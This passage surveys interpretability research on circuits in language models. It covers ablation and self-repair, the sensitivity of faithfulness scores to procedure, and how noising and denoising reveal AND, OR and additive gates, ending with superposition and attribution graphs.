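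Researchers disagree about how self-repair works in real models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced it partly to layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream, and partly to a few neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. It concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single mechanism, and that nothing switches on when a part is removed.

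They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the right verdict followed a straight line:

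$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units and found that 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. Of those slopes, 52 were negative, and they call the units with negative slopes counterweights. A counterweight's contribution rises as the signal weakens, because part of that contribution was already opposing the signal in the intact model. One counterweight in Gemma went from lowering the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as they pushed the signal further down. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

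This is good evidence against a threshold at which backups become active, at least for these units. It comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect object task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that replacing a signal with zero, an average or a resampled value changes it by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Two studies that report different amounts of self-repair may therefore just have changed the signal by different amounts.

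A small drop in performance after removing a part doesn't prove that the part is unused. If a model still answers 91 to 27 + 64 after losing a component that appears to store the carry, another component may have supplied it.

### How much the score depends on the procedure

The 87% for the indirect object circuit is one of many figures that the same circuit could have received. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

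- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy a normal signal or restore one in a corrupted run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then varied the ablation method for the indirect object circuit. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This was awkward because connections at specific positions are the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Resampling instead of averaging also lowered it, although the difference could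 have been due to chance when connections were cut. Averaging over a larger set of sentences raised the score.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model has logit gaps of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has a gap of 2 on both. Dividing the average gaps gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave a higher score for the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves unlike the model.

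Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the tests measure. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into the weights of a small transformer, so its algorithm is known in advance. One such model calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections supplies only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems to belong in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information and makes the model fail, but seems unnecessary under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. An earlier comparison had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and the search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

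The replacement values thus help define the task. On the indirect object sentences, zero ablation also tests whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that in place and tests only the choice between names. A researcher can reasonably want either test. The choice of averaging order has no such justification, so a conclusion that depends on it is weak.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

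A faithfulness score is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote statistical tests of the idea that small subnetworks carry out a model's abilities, and applied them to six published circuits. Two were Tracr circuits, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the share of x's. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers: the induction circuit, the indirect object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes a range of years, and one that predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

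Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score better on any given input.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** No connection in the circuit should be unnecessary. To decide what counts as unnecessary, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new connections and record the change. They repeat this many times and compare the results with the effect of removing a real connection.

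| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the hard-coded circuits passed every test. Of the four discovered circuits, the two from toy models each passed at least one test, and the two from GPT-2 small failed them all. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit.

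Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a flawed circuit can pass if the data are too few or too noisy to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The discovered circuits did better on Shi and colleagues' looser tests. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the network. Oddly, when the researchers used activations from a matched input as the replacement, removing the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model in the same way. This did not happen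 with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

### Whether a task has a circuit of its own

A set of components can be necessary for addition because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They used one of two methods for this, both of which estimate the effect of patching from gradients or similar signals. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

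They measured consistency as the average share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was removed with the average it lost when each of the other tasks' circuits was removed. Each cell below gives one figure for each of the two selection methods.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
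| Consistency (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance nearly as much as removing the right one. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. In one model, Li and Subramani also tested sparse features, which are directions extracted by a separately trained network. These behaved much like neurons.

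The circuits lacked specificity because they overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Removing entire MLP layers can be expected to damage many tasks, but the pattern also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. For most tasks, removing a circuit still did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition. Circuits that reveal little about their particular task would therefore have passed a standard necessity test.

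Addition was a partial exception. The heads and MLP layers in its circuit but not in another task's were much more specific. Removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. With one method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

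### What removal cannot identify

Suppose a set of parts passes all of these tests, and removing it makes the model get every sum with a carry wrong and every other sum right. The set might store the carry itself, as in the made-up network above, or it might store the sum of the ones digits, which is 11 for 27 + 64, with a later part checking whether that sum exceeds 9.

Replacing the activation with its average over all two-digit sums has the same result in both networks. In the first, the average is 4.9, which the later part rounds down to no carry. In the second, the average ones sum is exactly 9, which also means no carry. The 55% of sums without a carry stay correct and the other 45% come out ten too low. Because accuracy is the same in both networks, it can't show which variable the network stores.

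## Recognising AND, OR and additive gates

Two components that feed a third might form an AND, an OR or a sum. Removing them one at a time can't show which, because backups can hide a component's importance. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component in an intact model, because both can have the same activation and gradient, and no effect when removed. One way to address this is to add a test that starts with a broken model.

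### Noising and denoising

Activation patching works in two directions. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs just enough to change it. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts activations from the corrupted run. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts activations from the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

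They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score of "Prize" if both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising the head doesn't help, because "Peace" is still missing, and denoising "Peace" doesn't help without "Nobel". Only denoising the neuron restores "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects both words.

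Denoising misses the head and the word "Peace" because they are the inputs to an AND. Noising misses the inputs to an OR, and most automatic methods for finding circuits use only noising.

### How the three gates respond

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify gates. Each gate has a receiver node and two or more sender nodes that feed it. A sender counts as 1 while it keeps its clean activation and as 0 once a corrupted activation replaces it. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is 1. In an OR gate, one sender at 1 is enough. In an additive gate, which they call an ADDER, each sender contributes separately, so the receiver's effect shrinks each time a sender changes to 0 and disappears when all of them are 0.

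Here, 1 means "clean" and 0 means "corrupted", not "true" and "false". The gate describes how much of an effect remains when inputs are corrupted, which may differ from the rule an engineer would write for the same component.

Chen and colleagues build all three gates in a tiny transformer with two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Each head outputs 1, except that $A_2$ outputs 1.5 in the additive gate. A receiver then applies a simple function to the sum of their outputs, $x$. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero.

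| Gate | Receiver's function | Both clean | Only $A_1$ corrupted | Only $A_2$ corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Noising compares the two middle columns with "both clean", and denoising compares them with "both corrupted". For example, restoring only $A_1$ in the corrupted run leaves only $A_2$ corrupted. The AND gate's output drops from 1 to 0 when noising corrupts either input, but stays at 0 when denoising restores just one. The OR gate's output stays at 1 when noising corrupts one input, and rises from 0 to 1 when denoising restores one. The additive gate's output changes in both tests.

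This gives a way to label edges, the connections between nodes, by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, those only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and those in both belong to additive gates.

### Which edges a circuit can leave out

Chen and colleagues combine the three gates in a toy circuit:

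$$C = (A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) + (A_3 \text{ OR } A_4).$$

The AND gate's receiver is $B_1$ and the OR gate's receiver is $B_2$. The output $C$ is 2 when everything is clean and 0 when everything is corrupted, and the rule labels all six edges correctly.

| Edge | $C$ after noising (normally 2) | $C$ after denoising (normally 0) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1 \to B_1$ or $A_2 \to B_1$ | 1 | 0 | AND |
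| $A_3 \to B_2$ or $A_4 \to B_2$ | 2 | 1 | OR |
| $B_1 \to C$ or $B_2 \to C$ | 1 | 1 | Additive |

The toy circuit also shows why a circuit can be faithful without being complete. We leave the two edges into $C$ alone and treat some of the four lower edges as the proposed circuit.

| Lower edges in the proposed circuit | $C$ with only these edges clean | $C$ with only these edges corrupted |
|---|---|---|
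| All four | 2 | 0 |
| All but $A_4 \to B_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| All but $A_2 \to B_1$ | 1 | 0 |

A circuit that omits one OR edge is just as faithful, since it still outputs 2 on its own. But removing that circuit leaves $A_4$ in place, and $A_4$ still produces half of the output. A circuit that omits one AND edge no longer works on its own, but removing it still eliminates the whole output. The smallest faithful circuit therefore needs every AND and additive edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and additive edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

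The second half of that rule depends on how one measures completeness. Chen and colleagues remove the circuit and measure how far performance falls. Wang and colleagues removed the same parts from the circuit and the model and compared the results, but Chen and colleagues found that this gave unstable scores when they sampled only a few sets of parts. But if the proposed circuit also includes the edges into $C$, removing it brings the output to 0 whether or not it lists $A_4$, so the removal test can't detect the omission. Wang and colleagues' test can detect it, because with $A_3$ corrupted in both, the circuit without $A_4$ gives 1, while the full model still gives 2.

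### Why search methods miss OR inputs

The three search methods that Chen and colleagues test handle an OR gate differently. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, removing each edge in turn and leaving it out permanently if the output hardly changes. ACDC can remove the first OR input it tries, but the other input is then essential, so it keeps that one. The search order therefore determines which input remains.

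Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, with a limit on their number. It also keeps one OR input, but which one depends on the starting values. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge while all the others stay intact. Neither OR input has an effect while the other is intact, so EAP finds neither.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, had already reported this limitation. Its test case was a one-layer transformer in which two heads fed an OR gate. ACDC found one head, a second method found neither, and a third found one head plus several nodes outside the gate.

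To find the missing inputs, Chen and colleagues run each method in both directions and combine the results, which at most doubles the computation. Testing every combination of components would find them, but a model with $N$ components has $2^N$ combinations.

### Tests in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the indirect object task (IOI), they corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Alice". In the greater-than task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and they replaced 1517 with 1501. In the agreement task, the model has to continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves", and they replaced "girls" with "girl".

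To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the receiver's remaining effect using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of output probabilities are.

| Edges left in place | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

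The figures match the truth tables closely. In the additive gate, the two separate effects add up to 0.68, and the combined effect is 0.65. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and colleagues had used the effects of single edges to sort the edges into classes. The comparison between removing one edge and removing two is more independent of that sorting.

Next they tested completeness by removing whole circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The more complete a circuit is, the worse the model should do without it. The table gives the model's accuracy on IOI after removal, first for circuits found by noising and then for those found by the combined method.

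| Edges removed | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73%, 63% | 74%, 51% | 76%, 66% |
| 1,000 | 40%, 33% | 39%, 26% | 32%, 26% |
| 5,000 | 26%, 21% | 29%, 9% | 21%, 11% |

The combined circuits did more damage every time, and the gap was largest for EAP, as expected if EAP misses every OR edge under noising. At 100 edges, accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs, so the smaller gaps there could be due to chance. Denoising alone came within 5 points of the combined method in all nine cases, so most of the gain came from switching from noising to denoising.

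Chen and colleagues then ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. If a method picks one OR input arbitrarily, its circuits should vary more from run to run. On IOI, two noising circuits from ACDC differed by 3.4 more edges than two combined circuits when each circuit had 100 edges, and by 127 more when each had 5,000. The corresponding figures were 8.4 and 509.5 for Edge Pruning, and 0.6 and 14.5 for EAP. This ordering fits the theory, because EAP consistently misses both OR inputs instead of picking one arbitrarily.

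They also suggest that the variation increases with circuit size because larger circuits contain more OR gates. But as a share of the circuit, ACDC's extra variation fell from 3.4% to 2.5%, and Edge Pruning's rose only from 8.4% to 10.2%, so most of the increase reflects the larger number of edges. Edge Pruning's result may also arise because its combined circuit comes from averaging two separately learned sets of scores, which reduces random variation whether or not the model has OR gates. A fairer comparison would average two noising runs.

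The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising ones, and both were more faithful than circuits found by denoising alone. The theory predicts this, since one input per OR gate is enough for faithfulness. With EAP, however, the noising circuits were clearly less faithful than the combined ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of the paper that the generally small difference in faithfulness between combined and noising circuits makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they described their contribution as mostly theoretical.

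### What the gates connect

To see what the gates do, Chen and colleagues matched the heads in ACDC's gates to the classes Wang and colleagues identified in the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head received input from a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head, and a name-mover head received input from an S-inhibition head and an induction head. OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Additive gates often combined early and late components and had the largest effect on the output.

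This makes sense if OR inputs are interchangeable copies and AND inputs supply different information. However, Chen and colleagues saw the pattern in diagrams for one task and one search method, and they don't count the exceptions. Heads from different classes can also do the same job. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest redundancy in the IOI circuit is between the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues put these in separate classes, but both send the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Whether the inputs to an OR gate share "one function" therefore depends on whether we classify heads by how they work or by what information they pass on.

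The OR label also fits backup heads only approximately. Heimersheim and Nanda call backup heads OR gates, but note that a backup usually replaces only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one earlier study. Noising may still detect the primary head from the remaining 30%, in which case the label depends on the threshold for counting an edge as important.

### How the procedure affects the labels

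The rule compares two lists of edges, so its labels depend on how long each list is. If noising finds 100 edges and denoising finds 60, at least 40 edges must be labelled AND, whatever the network does. Chen and colleagues confirmed the problem by holding the noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the two sizes differed widely, the rule mislabelled many additive edges. The labelled edges behaved most like the gates in the truth tables when there were between 1.03 and 1.12 noising edges for each denoising edge, so the team uses circuits of equal size.

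If the two circuits have the same total number of edges, they also have the same number left after removing the additive edges they share. The rule then has to produce exactly as many AND edges as OR edges, so a roughly even split between the two would not be evidence about the model.

The proportions Chen and colleagues report, counted within the combined circuits, also vary with the search method. ACDC gives similar numbers of AND, OR and additive edges. EAP gives far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning gives few OR or AND edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the methods rank edges. If an AND gate with two inputs has a total effect of 0.8, each edge is credited with only 0.4, so a method that ranks single edges will tend to favour additive gates. None of these proportions is a good estimate of how many gates of each type GPT-2 small contains.

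Even with joint removals, AND and OR gates are easy to confuse. The truth tables show that if a gate needs all its inputs, removing one does all the damage, so the combined effect of removing several is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If the inputs back each other up, the combined effect is larger. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features in groups of three from a model of cell biology. The combined effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once, but the result is evidence against OR gates among those features and doesn't rule out AND gates.

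### Gates that feed other gates

The analysis by Chen and colleagues assumes that each receiver connects directly to the output, which few components in a deep network do. To see why this matters, replace the sum in the toy circuit with an AND:

$$C = (A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) \text{ AND } (A_3 \text{ OR } A_4).$$

Noising $A_3$ has no effect, because $A_4$ keeps the OR gate on. Denoising $A_3$ turns the OR gate on, but $C$ stays at 0 because $A_1$ and $A_2$ are still corrupted. Single-edge tests therefore miss $A_3$ under both noising and denoising, and they miss $A_4$ for the same reason. ACDC does slightly better under noising, because it keeps $A_4$ after discarding $A_3$. It still misses $A_4$ under denoising, so the rule labels $A_4$ an AND input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy search can miss OR gates beneath AND gates.

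Both tests can also miss a single gate. Suppose a receiver needs any two of its three inputs to turn on. Corrupting one input leaves two, so the receiver stays on, and restoring one input from a fully corrupted state isn't enough to turn it on.

### The carry as an AND and as an OR

The label also depends on which corrupted prompt the researcher chooses. Suppose a network adds 27 and 64, and two components pass the ones digits, 7 and 4, to a third that computes the carry.

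| Corrupted sum | Corrupt the 7 only | Corrupt the 4 only | Corrupt both | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 60 | 21 + 64 = 85, no carry | 27 + 60 = 87, no carry | 81, no carry | AND |
| 26 + 63 | 26 + 64 = 90, carry | 27 + 63 = 90, carry | 89, no carry | OR |

The component follows the same rule in both rows. With 21 + 60, reaching 10 takes both clean digits, so the component looks like an AND gate. With 26 + 63, either clean digit is enough, so it looks like an OR gate. Calling the carry component an AND gate therefore describes the pair of prompts as well as the component.

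*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) finds a similar dependence in idealised gates. If the inputs to an OR gate are usually off, turning either one on will probably change the output, so the inputs look redundant. If they are usually on, changing the output generally requires turning both off. For AND gates, the pattern is reversed.

The choice of corrupted prompt has a large effect in real models too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. The more closely the rankings agree, the more edges will appear in both circuits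 and count as additive. A researcher who only swaps the names could therefore miss AND and OR gates that unrelated names would reveal.

### XOR

The rule misclassifies an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, as additive, even when the gate connects directly to the output. Suppose the clean inputs are (1, 1) and the corrupted inputs are (0, 0), so that XOR gives 0 both times. Corrupting either clean input changes the output to 1, and so does restoring either corrupted input. Both tests therefore detect both inputs, which is the rule's criterion for an additive gate. Changing both inputs together reveals the mistake, because XOR returns to 0, whereas a sum would change further.

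Addition contains an XOR of this kind, because the answer is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd. Both 27 + 65 and 26 + 64 are even, but 26 + 65 and 27 + 64 both equal 91, which is odd.

Chen and colleagues concede in the later version of their paper that their rule can't capture XOR, but argue that three labels are enough to cover every edge in the two circuits. That is true, but only because "additive" applies to anything that both tests find. ACDC might miss this XOR gate entirely. Its backward search first replaces the gate's clean output with its corrupted output. Both are 0 here, so nothing changes and ACDC discards the gate before testing its inputs.

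A signed comparison can separate XOR from a sum. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output when a component and the rest of the model are both clean, $Y_{01}$ the output when only the component is corrupted, $Y_{10}$ the output when only the rest is corrupted, and $Y_{00}$ the output when both are. Noising the component has the effect $Y_{11}-Y_{01}$, and denoising it has the effect $Y_{10}-Y_{00}$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between these effects is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

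$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}.$$

In a gate with two inputs, the other input takes the place of "the rest".

| Gate | Noising effect | Denoising effect | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | −2 |

KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so it treats −1 and 1 alike and can't distinguish the last two rows. A signed score, such as the gap between two logits, can distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' experiment with two edges could also reveal an XOR, because removing both would do less damage than removing one. However, they report the spread of results across receivers, where a few XOR gates could easily go unnoticed.

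### Interactions between real components

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured $I$ for the heads in the IOI circuit, using three unrelated names as the corruption. Many heads behaved like inputs to AND or OR gates. Denoising name-mover head 9.9 raised the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2.58, but noising it lowered the gap by only 0.29, as expected of an OR input. Induction head 5.5 showed the reverse pattern, with denoising raising the gap by 0.02 and noising lowering it by 1.08.

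The sign of $I$ isn't enough to identify a gate. Negative name-mover 10.7 has a positive $I$, like an AND input, but it lowers the right name in both tests. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name-movers, the effects of three backup name-movers hardly changed, even though their negative $I$ suggests that they stand in for the name-movers. The effect of another backup, 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its $I$ was close to zero. A head's $I$ summarises its relationship with everything else in the model, so it can't show which component the head backs up or depends on.

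To find out how components combine, one has to test them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for two early MLP layers in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit. Removing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. If the effects were purely additive, removing both would lower it by 0.891, but the actual loss was 1.107. Each layer therefore partly compensates for the other, as in an OR gate, but most of the loss is additive, so neither "OR" nor "additive" describes the pair accurately.

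## Grouping neurons and features into larger units

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so removing a whole layer can't show which of them form a gate. In the simplest case, a single neuron computes the whole gate, as one neuron can for Chen and colleagues' AND gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, when each input is 0 or 1. But a network that needs many gates can spread each one over several neurons and reuse those neurons for other gates.

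### One gate across many neurons

In superposition, a layer with $d$ neurons represents $m$ features, where $m$ is larger than $d$. Its activation is

$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k\,\phi_k,$$

where $f_k$ is 1 if feature $k$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\phi_k$ is the feature's direction. With more directions than neurons, they can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. The interference stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are present at once.

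Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* whether a layer can also compute new features this way. Their main task, universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features, at most $s$ of which are on at once. With 100 features, using one neuron per pair would require 4,950 neurons.

In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, counts how many are on, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output is positive when at least two features in its subset are on, but doesn't show which ones. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both on, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and only one of them also reads feature 7.

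| Features that are on | Outputs of the 20 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | All 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | All 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | One 1, the rest 0 | 0.05 |
| 1, 2 and 7 | One 2, the rest 1 | 1.05 |

The average is a good AND gate, although no single neuron is. The neuron that reads feature 7 also helps compute "1 and 7" and "2 and 7", so removing it would slightly damage several gates.

### How many neurons the gates need

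Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if some fixed set of read-off weights $r$ recovers it from the layer's activation $a(x)$ with an error below $\varepsilon$ on every permitted input:

$$|r \cdot a(x) - \mathrm{AND}(x)| < \varepsilon.$$

They prove the following upper bounds on the number of neurons needed, for fixed $s$ and large $m$. The tilde hides powers of $\log m$.

| Task | Neurons per layer |
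|---|---|
| Every AND, each input feature on its own coordinate | $\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Every AND, input features in superposition | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Many successive layers of gates, $m$ features in each | $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3}s^2)$ |

In the first two rows, halving the error takes about four times as many neurons. The result in the third row requires an extra layer after each step to reduce the errors before they build up, and it holds for almost all permitted inputs. The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$ for a single layer, but the theorem for that case gives $\sqrt{m}$.

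The hidden factors are large, since the proof of the first result uses about $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. For 100 features, $\log^8 m$ alone is about 200,000, or 40 times as many neurons as using one per pair, so the theorem guarantees a smaller network only for much larger numbers of features. The theorem also assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues say it is unclear how many features in real networks are that sparse.

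Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons to output any requested list of $m'$ ANDs when its inputs and outputs are in superposition. Just storing $m'$ features can take as few as $\log m'$ neurons. The universal-AND layer can use fewer neurons than this lower bound on computing ANDs because the read-off weights, which don't count as neurons, select the particular pairs.

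Hänni and colleagues also prove that one can read off every AND from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. A researcher could therefore find a direction in an addition network that means "the ones digits are 7 and 4", even if the network never uses it.

### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on universal AND to see which solution training produces, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. Every neuron in the trained networks read every input, whereas each neuron in the theoretical construction for large networks reads only a small share of them. Each trained input weight was close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of a neuron's inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

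For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes based on their weights for those two inputs. To show what each class outputs, Newgas ignores the other inputs and adds a constant of 0.05.

| Class (weights on the two inputs) | Both off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (0.1 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
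| B2 (−0.25 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (−0.25 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4(A - B1 - B2 + C)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an AND. Each neuron belongs to one of the four classes for every pair, so it contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. Newgas found this pattern even in networks with enough neurons to have a separate one for each pair. A different weighting of the same four classes gives XOR, so the weights in a later layer determine whether these neurons form an AND gate or an XOR gate.

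Newgas suggests that training favours the dense solution because averaging over more neurons cancels more noise, and because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages spreading a computation out. An approximate calculation gives the dense solution an error variance of order $s^2/d$, where $s$ is the number of inputs that are on. This is smaller than the error variance of the theoretical construction when $s$ is well below $\sqrt{d}/\log^2 m$. For the usual network size that threshold is about 1.5, and the networks had three inputs on, which is above it. Because the formula ignores constants, this comparison isn't enough to determine why these networks learned the dense solution.

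Training doesn't always produce dense gates. When ten or more inputs were on, some networks learned roughly $0.4(v_i + v_j)$, which is a sum instead of an AND. Adler and Shavit report that later work found, in small trained networks, one of their own constructions, which sends inputs through dedicated channels. But when training does produce dense gates, no division of the neurons into separate groups will recover them.

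### Attribution graphs

One response is to replace the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that does this for a single prompt and produces an attribution graph.

1. Train a transcoder, a substitute that learns to predict an MLP layer's output using many more units, of which only a few are active at once. These units are the features. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the output of several MLP layers.
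2. Run the model on a prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Add an "error node" for whatever part of the real MLP's output the substitute misses.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the output logits.
4. Prune the nodes that have little influence on the output.
5. Merge features that seem to play the same role into a "supernode" and name it.
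6. Change the features' values and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates and displays the graphs and lets researchers make these changes. The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the finished graph, a "Dallas" supernode feeds a "Texas" supernode, which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin".

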